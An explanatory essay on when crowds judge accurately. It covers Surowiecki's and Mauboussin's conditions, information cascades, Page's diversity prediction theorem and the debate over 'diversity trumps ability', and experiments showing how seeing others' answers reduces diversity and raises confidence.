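# The conditions for wise crowds, and how deference undermines them

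## Surowiecki's four conditions and Mauboussin's three

The average judgement of many people is often more accurate than the judgement of almost any one of them. The journalist James Surowiecki made this observation widely known and gave it its usual name in *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004). A wise crowd is a group whose combined estimate is close to the truth even though its members' individual estimates vary widely. Many groups are not wise, and Surowiecki set out four conditions that distinguish wise crowds from the rest. Michael Mauboussin, an investment strategist, later proposed three.

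The conditions matter outside markets and guessing games because people often treat agreement among many informed people as evidence. Critics have said that effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good) and AI-safety researchers rely so heavily on the same few people that their agreement is weak evidence. Judging whether the critics are right requires some idea of when agreement should be trusted.

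### Galton's ox

The standard example comes from the British scientist Francis Galton. In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. Galton borrowed the entry cards, discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, and analysed the remaining 787. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) gives the median, or middle guess, as 1,207 lb and the true weight as 1,198 lb, an error of 9 lb, or 0.8 per cent.

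Both published figures are slightly wrong. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (2014), the econometrician Kenneth Wallis went back to Galton's worksheets and found a median guess of 1,208 lb and a true weight of 1,197 lb, a difference of 11 lb. The mean guess was exactly right at 1,197 lb. Individual guesses were much less accurate, with a quarter below 1,162 lb and another quarter above 1,236 lb.

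Galton preferred the median because a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. He gave the mean only in a later letter, after a reader raised the matter. Surowiecki built his account on the mean, and Overcoming Bias' *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?* complains that people who quote Galton through him are telling Surowiecki's story, not Galton's. For this ox, the mean and median differ by about one per cent.

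A more serious doubt is whether the guessers were ordinary people. Galton thought the average competitor was about as well equipped to judge the ox as the average voter is to judge political questions. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that most entrants in such contests were probably butchers, farmers and others who estimated the weight of cattle for a living. If so, the contest is better evidence about averaging the guesses of competent people than about averaging those of ignorant people. A perfect score in a single contest is also partly luck.

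### The four conditions

Surowiecki explains the result by dividing each guess into information and error. If the errors fall on both sides of the truth, averaging cancels them and leaves the information. For this to work, the crowd's members must know something. Surowiecki doubts that a crowd of children trading shares would have picked out the company responsible for the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, as the stock market did within the hour. The members' errors must also be uncorrelated, meaning that they don't tend to fall on the same side of the truth. His four conditions are largely ways of meeting these two requirements.

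**Diversity** means that each person has some private information, even if it is only an eccentric interpretation of facts that everyone knows. Surowiecki cites the organisational theorist James March, who argued that new recruits can improve an organisation even when they know less than the people they replace, because what they know does not duplicate what their colleagues know. Surowiecki's example of failure is the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The planners also judged the operation's chances of success, and they never asked the CIA's own intelligence analysts or the State Department's Cuba specialists. They went ahead, assuming that 1,200 men could take over the country.

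**Independence** means that people's opinions are not determined by the opinions of those around them. It requires relative freedom from influence, not isolation. It keeps one person's mistake from spreading to everyone and makes people more likely to bring new information than to repeat what the group has already heard.

These two conditions are easy to confuse, but a group can meet either without the other. For example, students can guess separately but share a misconception. The finance professor Jack Treynor asked 56 students to estimate the number of beans in a jar that held 850. Their average was 871, and only one student came closer. He then warned them that there was air space at the top of the jar and that its walls were thinner than usual. Novel Investor's *Jelly Beans and the Importance of Independent Thinking* reports that the new average was worse by a factor of four. The students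 didn't need to copy each other for this to happen, because the same hints pushed everyone the same way. Treynor's result shows that independence protects a group from its members' biases only where those biases differ. Surowiecki's claim that biased people do no harm to a group as long as they stay independent is therefore too broad.

The opposite case is a varied group whose members copy each other. Suppose a butcher, a farmer and a vet call out their guesses for the ox's weight in turn, and the farmer and the vet repeat the butcher's figure. The group then has only one estimate, even though its members know different things.

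The two failures can look identical from outside. The economist David Romer studied three seasons of American professional football and found 1,100 first-quarter plays on which the team would have done better to try for more ground than to kick. Teams kicked on 992 of them. Surowiecki blames both the narrow circle from which coaches come and their habit of following one another. It is impossible to tell from the figures alone how much each contributed, because similar training would lead nearly all the coaches to err towards caution as readily as imitation would.

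**Decentralisation** means people can specialise and draw on local knowledge. Much useful knowledge belongs to a particular place or job and is hard to put into words, so a distant planner cannot easily collect it. In a decentralised system, however, a discovery in one part may never reach the rest. Surowiecki therefore adds **aggregation**, a mechanism that turns private judgements into a collective one, such as an average, a vote or a market price.

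Surowiecki's example of decentralisation without aggregation is the American intelligence services before the attacks of September 2001. Several agencies gathered information with considerable independence, but nothing combined their judgements. A senator proposed a single central agency as the remedy. Surowiecki thought this would lose the variety that made the separate agencies useful. He favoured linked databases and internal betting markets where analysts from different agencies could trade on their forecasts. He could cite no trial of such markets inside the intelligence services, so his case for them rests on how similar markets have performed elsewhere.

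The search for the American submarine *Scorpion*, lost in 1968, illustrates all four conditions. The naval officer John Craven assembled mathematicians, submarine specialists and salvage men but did not let them confer. Each bet bottles of whisky on how likely various accounts of the sinking were, and Craven combined the bets using Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities given new information. The combined estimate was a spot that no team member had chosen, and the wreck lay 220 yards from it. Surowiecki retells the story from another book, though, and chose it because it came out well.

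### How independence fails: the information cascade

People can lose their independence without being timid or foolish. In an information cascade, people choosing in sequence copy earlier choosers and ignore what they know themselves, so later choices add no information. Surowiecki credits the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch with the first real model of it. He also describes an experiment by Angela Hung and Charles Plott, whose set-up is convenient for a worked example.

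Suppose an experimenter picks one of two urns, each equally likely to be chosen. Urn A holds twice as many light marbles as dark ones, and urn B holds twice as many dark as light. People take turns drawing a marble and putting it back. Each sees only their own marble and announces a guess about which urn it came from. A dark marble is twice as likely to come from B as from A, so every dark draw doubles the odds on B and every light draw halves them. Suppose also that the urn is A, the first two people draw dark marbles, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes by their own marble.

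| Person | Own draw | Draws the person can take into account | Odds on urn B | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dark | one dark | 2 to 1 | B |
| 2 | dark | two dark | 4 to 1 | B |
| 3 | light | two dark, one light | 2 to 1 | B |
| 4 | light | two dark, one light | 2 to 1 | B |
| 5 | light | two dark, one light | 2 to 1 | B |

The third person draws a marble that favors A but infers from the first two guesses that both earlier marbles were dark, and so rationally guesses B. The fourth person knows that the third would have guessed B whatever the marble, so the fourth learns nothing from that guess and is in the same position as the third. The same is true of everyone who follows. After five turns, all five guesses are B, even though three of the five marbles favor A. If a hundred more people guessed, they would all say B too, and their agreement would still be based on only the first two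 marbles.

In a long queue, the crowd settles on the wrong urn one time in five. The first two marbles both indicate the wrong urn with probability 1/9 and the right one with probability 4/9. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next pair starts afresh. A person relying on one marble would be wrong one time in three, so each individual is right to copy. But if 101 people each reported their own marble and the majority decided, the group would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

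The experiments fit this fairly well. Surowiecki reports that cascading groups in classrooms choose the better option about 80 per cent of the time. In Hung and Plott's study, cascades began in 78 per cent of the trials when students earned money for their own correct guesses. When the experimenters then paid them for a correct majority instead, students gave more weight to their own marbles. This made each student more likely to guess wrong, but the group's decision became significantly more accurate.

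Cases outside the laboratory are less clear. Surowiecki's main historical example is the American craze for roads made of wooden planks. A promoter built the first one in New York State in 1846, expecting such roads to last eight years, and within a decade more than a thousand companies had followed. The roads lasted about four years. The craze resembles a cascade, because each new road made the next seem safer. But the cascade model concerns people who set aside private evidence. Few builders can have had any evidence about durability before the early roads began to rot, so shared ignorance would explain much of the episode.

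Surowiecki also reports the economist Robert Shiller's objection that people usually don't decide one after another, and adds that people copy less when a choice matters to them. American farmers, for instance, tested a new hybrid corn before relying on it, and it took nine years to reach half the farmers in the region he describes. Where people do decide in sequence, he recommends collecting their judgements at the same time instead.

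### Mauboussin's three conditions

Mauboussin wrote *Explaining the Wisdom of Crowds* (2007) while at the fund manager Legg Mason. According to the summary in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why the Market is Smarter Than You Are* (2007), a crowd needs diversity in how its members approach problems, a way to aggregate their opinions, and incentives that reward being right and penalise being wrong. He returned to these themes in his book *Think Twice* (2009).

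Mauboussin leaves out two of Surowiecki's conditions, independence and decentralisation. He seems to treat independence as part of diversity. In an interview in The Acquirer's Multiple's *Beyond Market Efficiency* (2024), he called diversity by far the most likely condition to fail, and described the failure as people correlating their views instead of thinking independently. Combining the two conditions suits an investor, who mainly wants to know whether everyone is leaning the same way. It is less helpful to someone who wants to repair a group, because copying calls for separate ballots, while similarity calls for new members. Nothing in Mauboussin's list directly replaces decentralisation, perhaps because a stock market is already decentralised.

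Mauboussin adds incentives. According to the investing site Safal Niveshak, they reduce individual errors by encouraging people to take part only when they think they have an insight. Galton had similarly credited the sixpenny fee in the ox-weighing competition with keeping out jokers, and the prizes with making competitors try. Surowiecki regards rewards as useful but not essential. He notes that traders on the Hollywood Stock Exchange, who bet play money on films, correctly predicted all six winners in the main Oscar categories in 2000.

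Incentives can also work against the other conditions. Surowiecki describes research by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein on fund managers, who have to invest well and convince clients that they do. Clients find it hard to tell skill from luck, so a manager who buys what other managers buy looks sensible and keeps the job. Hung and Plott's students also copied more when their pay depended on their own accuracy. Rewarding people for being right is therefore not enough to make a crowd wise, and much depends on whether the incentives encourage people to add what they alone know.

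### Kinds of question

In 2007 Mauboussin asked 73 students at Columbia Business School to guess how many jelly beans were in a jar. The jar held 1,116. Smart Bear's *Ignoring the Wisdom of Crowds* also reports the guesses, which ranged from 250 to 4,100. On average a student was wrong by 700 beans, or more than 60 per cent. The average guess was 1,151, about 3 per cent too high, and only two students came closer. The average was accurate because the high and low guesses happened to nearly cancel out. If the students had shared a tendency to guess low, their errors would not have cancelled out in this way. Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem expresses this point exactly.

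Mauboussin counts the jar as an estimation problem, in which a definite answer exists but nobody in the group knows it. He separates this from questions that some members can answer. Suppose 100 people face four options, 12 of them know which is right and the other 88 guess evenly. Each option gets 22 votes from the guessers, and the right one gets 12 more, so it wins by 34 to 22. It wins because the guesses spread out across the options, not because errors of judgement offset each other. This may be why the studio audience on the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* chose correctly 91 per cent of the time, against almost 65 per cent for the friends whom contestants telephoned. Surowiecki warns that the comparison would not survive scientific scrutiny, since the two groups did not always face the same questions.

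The remaining type is prediction, where the answer does not exist yet. Surowiecki's best evidence here is the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade contracts on election results. On the eve of presidential elections between 1988 and 2000, their prices missed the candidates' vote shares by an average of 1.37 percentage points. In extracts from *Think Twice* quoted in Farnam Street's *The Wisdom of Crowds and The Expert Squeeze*, Mauboussin also favours collectives for economic and political forecasts, where outcomes range widely and forecasters can give only probabilities. He prefers computers where clear rules produce a limited set of answers, as in credit scoring, and leaves strategy and invention to experts.

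Surowiecki drew the boundary more loosely. He meant the conditions mainly for what he called cognition problems, as opposed to problems of coordination, such as driving in traffic, or of cooperation, such as paying taxes. Cognition problems include questions with a definite answer, but he also counted questions where some answers are merely better than others, such as where to build a swimming pool. Nearly all his evidence for accurate crowds comes from questions whose answers someone could later check, such as the weight of an ox, the winner of an election or the position of a wreck. Nobody can check a crowd's choice of pool site that way, so he was extrapolating when he expressed confidence that the same conditions would work there.

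## Why diversity reduces a crowd's error, and when it does not

The students who guessed at Mauboussin's jar of jelly beans were wrong by 700 beans on average, yet their average guess was wrong by only 35. Scott Page, who studies complex systems at the University of Michigan, accounts for the gap with an equation that relates three quantities. Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average estimate and the truth. Average individual error is the mean of the members' own squared distances from the truth. Diversity, in this equation, is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean, so it measures only how far apart the numbers lie. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, calls the equation the diversity prediction theorem:

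collective error = average individual error − diversity

For the jar, collective error was 35², or 1,225. Average individual error was at least 700², or 490,000, so diversity offset more than 99 per cent of it.

If the true value is 100 and four people guess 70, 90, 110 and 150, their average guess is 105.

| Guess | Squared distance from the truth (100) | Squared distance from the average (105) |
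|---|---|---|
| 70 | 900 | 1,225 |
| 90 | 100 | 225 |
| 110 | 100 | 25 |
| 150 | 2,500 | 2,025 |
| **Mean** | **900** | **875** |

The average misses by 5, so collective error is 25, which is 900 minus 875.

The proof takes a few lines. Call a guess x, the average guess c and the truth t. The distance from guess to truth splits into two steps, x − t = (x − c) + (c − t), and squaring both sides gives

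(x − t)² = (x − c)² + 2(x − c)(c − t) + (c − t)²

When this is averaged over all the guesses, the left side becomes average individual error, the first term on the right becomes diversity, and the last term, which is the same for everyone, is collective error. The middle term vanishes because differences from an average always add up to zero, as −35, −15, 5 and 45 do in the example. The proof works for any list of numbers and any target.

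Because diversity cannot be negative, the squared error of a group's average is never larger than its members' average squared error. The group's average does not always beat every member, as Page notes, but it does here, where the best guessers miss by 10. It also did in Page's example of seven expert forecasts of the 2005 American professional football draft. The forecasters' squared errors ranged from 75 to 235 and averaged 137.3. Diversity was 102.9, which left a collective error of 34.4, less than half that of the best forecaster.

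### What the equation leaves open

Page concludes that diversity matters just as much as individual ability, and calls this a mathematical fact. Diversity and average individual error do carry equal weight in the equation, but they are not independent. Changing a guess usually changes both of them and the collective error, and the equation alone does not determine whether the collective error goes up or down.

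If the highest guesser had said 190 instead of 150, diversity would have risen from 875 to 2,075, but average individual error would have risen more, from 900 to 2,300. The average guess would have moved to 115 and collective error would have grown from 25 to 225, so two of the four guessers would have done better than the group. If the lowest guesser had said 50 instead of 70, diversity would also have risen, to 1,300, but the average would have been exactly right. An outlying guess can pull the average toward the truth or away from it, and nobody can tell which without some idea of the truth.

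*The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* points out that greater diversity may or may not compensate for greater individual error, and that the theorem holds either way. The theorem requires only that diversity not exceed average individual error. The two terms are therefore asymmetric, as Romaniega (2023) also notes in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*. If average individual error is zero, the group must be right, whereas very large diversity implies only that average individual error is at least as large.

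Losing diversity does not always harm the group's estimate either. Suppose the original four guessers compare notes and move to 95, 103, 107 and 115. Average individual error falls from 900 to 77 and diversity from 875 to 52. Each member's guess has improved, but the average is still 105 and collective error is still 25. Someone who saw only the final guesses would probably trust their average more, because they span 20 units instead of 80, but it is no more accurate than before.

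Whether diversity is worth the loss of individual accuracy therefore depends on how people arrive at their guesses. Hong, Page and Riolo (2012) built a computer model in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* in which simulated forecasters each looked at a few attributes of a situation, predicted a good or bad outcome, and decided as a group by majority vote. In some runs, the forecasters who were right shared a fixed pot, so they earned the most by being right when others were wrong. Combining that rule with learning in isolation produced the most accurate majorities and the least accurate individuals. Letting forecasters copy more successful ones made the majority less accurate. The modellers chose the rules and costs, so the result shows only that giving up individual accuracy for diversity can be worthwhile.

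### Correlated errors

The theorem describes a set of guesses after someone has learned the answer. Judging a crowd beforehand requires an idea of how its members' errors behave over many questions. Suppose there are n judges, each right on average, and the typical squared error of each is s². Let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The squared error of the sum of their judgements then has n terms of s², one for each judge, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the expected squared error of the average:

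s²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]

The first part shrinks as the crowd grows, but the second stays at rs². With 100 judges and a correlation of 0.3, the bracket is 0.307, so their average is about as accurate as that of 3.3 independent judges. If each judge typically misses by 20, the average of 100 independent judges typically misses by 2, while the average of these 100 misses by about 11.

| Judges | Worth in independent judges, r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
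|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the 900 judges added in the last row are together worth less than a tenth of one independent judge. The formula is the same whether the judges copied each other or separately read the same misleading book.

A shared bias is worse still. The formula assumes that the judges are right on average. If they all lean the same way by an amount B, a more general version in a set of slides by Page adds B² to the expected squared error, whatever the size of the crowd. If everyone leans 15 too high, the average of a million judges will be about 15 too high. Treynor's students had roughly this problem after he warned them about the air space in the jar. Nobody can tell a shared bias from correlated errors on a single question, but over many questions the bias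 keeps its direction, while correlated errors are sometimes high and sometimes low.

*Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) compared crowds of language models with crowds of people and found that the models tended to make the same errors as one another. Majority voting raised human accuracy from 55 to 61.1 per cent, but the models' only from 61 to 65.2 per cent. Only a minority of the models showed a gender-related bias individually, but the models' combined judgement was significantly biased.

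### Members who err the other way

Independent errors are better for a crowd than positively correlated ones, and errors that run in opposite directions should be better still. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* that a crowd gains most over its individual members when their judgements are as negatively correlated as possible. They compare this to hedging, in which an investor holds an asset because it does well when their other assets do badly.

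Diversity can outweigh a considerable difference in skill. Suppose a judge is right on average but typically misses by 10. Averaging in an equally good judge whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first's reduces the typical miss only to 9.5. Averaging in a worse judge instead, who typically misses by 15 but whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 with the first's, reduces it to 6.6.

There is a limit to how far a group can exploit this. In a crowd of 100 equally good judges, the average correlation between their errors cannot fall below about −0.01, because the expected squared error of their average would otherwise be negative. With only two judges, the correlation can fall to −1. The finding is therefore most useful for small groups, or for choosing the next member of an existing one, and applying it requires some record of the candidates' past errors.

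*Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* reports three experiments in which crowds that mixed intuitive and analytical judgements were more accurate than crowds of either kind alone. In two of them, the errors of an intuitive and an analytical judge were less correlated than those of two judges who used the same process. In the third, the mixed crowds beat the purely analytical ones even though analytical judges were individually more accurate than intuitive ones.

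Page's theorem compares the crowd with its average member, but a person seeking advice would rather ask the best one. Davis-Stober and colleagues also addressed this gap, and found that a weighted average is still almost always preferable unless the best member can be identified with certainty. Their standard for wisdom is relative, however. A crowd passes if it is expected to do better than a member chosen by some lottery, so it can pass while being badly wrong. When they reanalysed a sports-betting experiment by Simmons and colleagues, the bettors were biased and the crowd was not particularly accurate, but it still did better than the individuals.

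### "Diversity trumps ability"

Page is also known for a different result, obtained with Lu Hong. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) reports that a randomly selected team did better than a team of the best individual performers. People often cite this result alongside the diversity prediction theorem, but the theorem doesn't support it, because the result involves no averaging. The members of a team take turns looking for a better solution, each starting where the previous one got stuck.

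Its main evidence is a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) rebuilt in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. The simulation has 2,000 points in a ring, each with a random height that stands for the quality of a solution. Each problem solver has three step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 3, 7 and 11, and tries them in rotation. The solver takes a step if it leads to a higher point, and stops when none of the three does. The next member of the team then continues from there.

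There are 1,320 possible solvers. Over 1,000 rings, the nine best individual solvers reached an average height of 92.53 as a team, and nine random ones reached 94.82. The random team won 97.6 per cent of the time. On any given ring, the best solvers tended to use the same few step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page added a theorem to explain the simulation. In *Making the Difference*, Page gives four conditions for it:

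- The problem is hard enough that no single solver always finds the best solution.
- Every solver is competent, in the sense of getting stuck at only a limited number of solutions.
- For every solution short of the best, some solver can improve on it.
- The teams are reasonably large, and the pool of candidates is larger still.

Page writes that, under these conditions, a randomly chosen team will almost always beat a team of the best solvers, and that this is as much a logical truth as Pythagoras's theorem. Romaniega lists ten assumptions behind the result, including that all solvers rank solutions the same way and that there is an unlimited supply of exact copies of each solver.

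The best-known objection centers on those copies. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson first gave a counterexample to the theorem as published. If two solutions are equally good, a solver can swap one for the other without improving anything, and the whole team can remain stuck. Ruling out ties fixes this, but Thompson argued that the repaired theorem is trivial. Its assumptions guarantee that all the solvers working together find the best solution and that the best solver alone sometimes does not, and adding copies of the best solver does not help.

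She illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Throwing the die 50 times almost certainly produces a random team that includes all six. Throwing it 10,000 times and keeping the 50 best solvers almost certainly produces 50 copies of the same one. The random team wins, but only because the choice is between all six solvers and one solver repeated, which is a choice an employer never faces with job applicants.

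Thompson also denied that diversity explained the simulation's result. She built teams that scored as high as possible on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She credited randomness instead, which often improves computer algorithms.

Some of these criticisms have been answered. Grim and colleagues report that Page showed in 2015 how to get around the problem of ties, and that Kuehn argued in 2017 that the remaining objections do little to undermine political theorists' use of the result. Grim and colleagues also answered the point about randomness. Hong and Page's measure compares step lengths position by position, so it treats a solver with steps 1, 2, 3 and one with the same steps in the order 3, 1, 2 as completely different. When Grim and colleagues instead designed teams to cover as many different step lengths as possible, those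 teams clearly beat the random ones, so Thompson was wrong on this point and Hong and Page's explanation was broadly right.

The charge of triviality has held up better. Romaniega gives a shorter proof of the theorem and shows that a similar framework without the copies leads to the opposite conclusion, that ability matters more. Grim and colleagues found a separate weakness in the simulation. Success on a random ring is luck, because a solver who does well on one ring is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. They therefore smoothed the rings, setting heights at random only every few points and joining them with straight lines. Skill then carried over from one ring to another, as an expert's should. Once the random heights were more than about four points apart, the team of the best solvers scored higher than random teams, though only slightly (0.760 against 0.756 at a spacing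 of six). Random teams recovered when solvers could choose from a wider range of step lengths.

*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from another replication that such models cannot reliably show when diversity beats ability. The models do support the modest claim that the best team need not consist of the best individuals. Advice to hire at random or to distrust experts needs other evidence.

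### Which diversity counts

Page distinguishes cognitive diversity (differences in how people represent a problem and look for answers) from identity diversity (differences in traits such as race, gender or age). His argument is about cognitive diversity, though he expects the two often to go together because experience shapes how people think. He also says the differences must be relevant to the question. He doubts that a car company's engineers could predict which models will sell, but he expects them to judge well which of two designs will last longer, because they understand different parts of the vehicle.

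The psychologists Stephanie de Oliveira Chen and Richard Nisbett tested how much social identity contributes to a crowd's accuracy. *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* sets out three necessary conditions for a small mixed crowd to do better than a homogeneous one. Social identity must predict people's judgements, its effect must be at least moderate, and the identity groups' average estimates must fall on opposite sides of the truth.

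A mixed crowd misses by less than its groups do on average only if the groups err in opposite directions. Suppose the truth is 100, women guess 90 on average and men 110. A large crowd of either misses by 10, and an evenly mixed crowd is exactly right. If women guess 105 and men 125, the single-sex crowds miss by 5 and 25, and the mixed crowd misses by 15, which is no better than their average. The mixed crowd's squared error is still lower than the average of theirs, as Page's theorem requires, but only because squaring gives extra weight to the men's larger miss.

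In seven survey studies, the researchers found that real judgements rarely met these conditions. The University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018) describes nine judgement tasks, including predicting the score of a football game between rivals, the votes for presidential candidates and people's ratings of two dozen books. The researchers averaged the estimates of eight randomly selected participants to form each crowd, then compared socially mixed crowds with homogeneous ones. The mixed crowds were sometimes more accurate, but typically by a very small margin. Eight people of the same sex or political party already disagree a good deal, so averaging their estimates provides much of the available gain in accuracy.

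Most people nevertheless expect a socially mixed crowd to be more accurate. In *Overestimating the wisdom of socially diverse crowds*, a follow-up by the same researchers, 58 per cent of participants chose the mixed crowd for a political question, 56 per cent for a sporting one and 84 per cent for one about attendance at a festival concert. Participants also exaggerated how far social groups differ in their judgements. Even when the researchers treated the judgements participants imagined as real, mixed crowds did no better on politics or sport, and reduced error by only a quarter on the concert.

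These results concern numerical estimates that people made separately and a researcher then averaged. Groups whose members respond to one another may behave differently. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* describes an experiment by Levine and colleagues in South East Asia and North America, in which people traded in an artificial property market. Those in ethnically mixed groups were more likely to price the properties accurately and less prone to bubbles. Everyone had all the relevant information, and traders communicated only by buying and selling. Perhaps people are slower to copy a price when it comes from someone unlike themselves. If so, the mixture helped by protecting the traders' independence, even if it added little to what they knew.

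## What happens when people see each other's answers

In an information cascade, people choose once, in sequence, and each person either copies earlier choices or doesn't. Someone estimating a quantity can also move part of the way towards another person's answer, which makes the effect on the group harder to predict.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) reported the best-known experiment on such revisions in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students at ETH Zurich into 12 groups of 12. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered six factual questions about Swiss geography, population and crime, such as the length of the border with Italy. Students answered each question five times and learned the correct answer only after the fifth.

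Every group answered two questions in each of three conditions. In the control condition, students saw no one else's answers. In the second, they saw the group's average before each new estimate, and in the third they saw everyone's answers from all earlier rounds. An estimate within 10 per cent of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, with smaller payments for anything within 40 per cent, and students were paid for every round. They gained nothing by agreeing with the others or by beating them, so they had reason to treat the other answers purely as information.

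### Which average to use

Before measuring the effect of this information, the researchers had to decide what counted as the group's answer. The arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than the individual first estimates in only 21.3 per cent of cases. Many students did not know the right order of magnitude, and because guesses could not fall below zero but had no upper limit, a few enormous ones raised the mean.

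The geometric mean reduces this problem by averaging the logarithms of the guesses and converting the result back. For guesses of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the arithmetic mean is 3,700 and the geometric mean is 1,000. On the logarithmic scale, the average beat the individual estimates in 77.1 per cent of cases. These are the results for all the first estimates:

| Question | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
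|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss population per square kilometre | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Swiss–Italian border, in kilometres | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| New inhabitants of Zurich, 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Rapes in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 | 250 |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

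The arithmetic mean was too high on every question, and on two it was more than 14 times the true value. The geometric mean was always too low, but it was the closest on five questions, and the median was closest on the remaining one.

The choice of average determines whether this crowd was wise, but it hardly mattered for Galton's ox, where the mean and the median were almost the same. Lorenz and colleagues had a reason for using logarithms, which suit positive quantities that vary over a wide range, but they also knew which scale made their crowd accurate. They acknowledge that the many possible averages leave ample room for tuning. Someone estimating an unknown quantity cannot check which average is most accurate, but a long tail of very high guesses is a reason to prefer the median or the geometric mean.

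### Less diversity, more confidence

Seeing other people's answers sharply reduced the diversity of the estimates without significantly reducing collective error. Lorenz and colleagues call this the social influence effect. In the control condition, neither diversity nor collective error changed much.

Collective error did fall slightly, especially when students saw the group's average, but the researchers attribute this to the particular questions they asked. The geometric mean of the guesses was always too low, and the arithmetic mean, which the students saw, was usually far too high. Moving towards the arithmetic mean therefore raised the group's guesses towards the truth. Showing the average might have made the group less accurate on questions that people tend to overestimate.

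In the range reduction effect, the truth ends up closer to the edge of the group's guesses. The researchers measured this with an indicator that amounts to counting the guesses on whichever side of the truth has fewer. With 12 guesses, the score runs from 0, when everyone errs in the same direction, to 6, when half the guesses are too low and half are too high. Groups that exchanged information scored about one point lower than the control groups. The score can fall even when the average doesn't change. When the four guessers in the previous section compared guesses, their average remained at 105, but the number of guesses below the true value of 100 fell from two to one. When the score falls, an adviser who assumes that the truth lies somewhere in the middle of the experts' range is more likely to be wrong.

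The confidence effect is a psychological effect of seeing other people's answers. Students rated their certainty on a six-point scale after the first and fifth estimates, and those who had seen other answers gained significantly more confidence than those who had not. The researchers regard this as a trap because the students took the convergence of their estimates as a sign of accuracy, although the group as a whole was no more accurate than before.

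Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, disputed that interpretation. He reanalysed the data and found that individual students became more accurate after seeing others' answers, and so earned more. On this view, their extra confidence looks reasonable.

In *Reply to Farrell*, Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) answered that, by Page's diversity prediction theorem, average individual error must fall when diversity falls and collective error stays the same. They added that students reported their confidence before learning what they had earned, so their earnings could not have caused that confidence.

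The reply defends the finding about groups, but it does not show that the students were overconfident. Even without feedback, a student can expect a poor guess to improve after taking account of 11 others, so the students were right to trust their final answers more than their first ones. But an outsider would be wrong to trust the group's final average more because the answers had moved closer together.

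### Networks with and without a centre

A larger experiment found that exchanging answers could also improve the group's average. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, recruited 1,360 people online and put 1,040 of them into networks of 40. Participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar, the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats, and earned more money for more accurate answers. People in the networks answered once alone and then twice more, each time after seeing the average answer of the people connected to them. The other 320 formed control groups and revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

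Half the networks were decentralised, with each person connected to four others. In the other half, which were centralised, one randomly chosen person was connected to all 39 others, who saw only that person's answer.

In the 13 decentralised networks, the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of their spread, fell by 43 per cent, and average individual error fell by 23 per cent. The error of the group's mean fell by about 10 per cent and that of its median by 12 per cent. The mean improved in 12 of the 13 networks. In the control groups, individual error fell by only 3 per cent and the group's accuracy did not change significantly, so extra time to think does not explain the improvement.

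The explanation starts from a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which each person takes a weighted average of their own answer and the answers they can see:

new answer = w × own answer + (1 − w) × average of the neighbours' answers

The weight w measures how strongly a person resists changing their answer. If everyone has the same number of connections and resistance is unrelated to accuracy, the answers converge on the original mean, so the mean is as accurate as before. But if more accurate people resist more, the mean moves towards their answers.

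Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 104 and 140, so their average is 122. If each moves halfway to the other's answer, both end at 122. If the more accurate person moves a quarter of the way and the other moves three quarters, both end at 113, so the average improves even though neither was told who was closer.

Participants with larger initial errors made larger revisions, with a correlation of 0.41. This was partly because inaccurate people tended to be further from their neighbours' answers and so had further to move. Among people equally far from their neighbours' answers, the correlation was still 0.25. The stronger this link was in a decentralised group, the more the group's mean tended to improve.

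These accurate people were not general experts, since accuracy on one question hardly predicted accuracy on another (the average correlations were about 0.04 and 0.03 for the two types of question). Presumably people had some sense of how well they knew a particular answer. The process depends on that sense being sound. In the researchers' simulations, groups became less accurate when the people who resisted most were the most mistaken.

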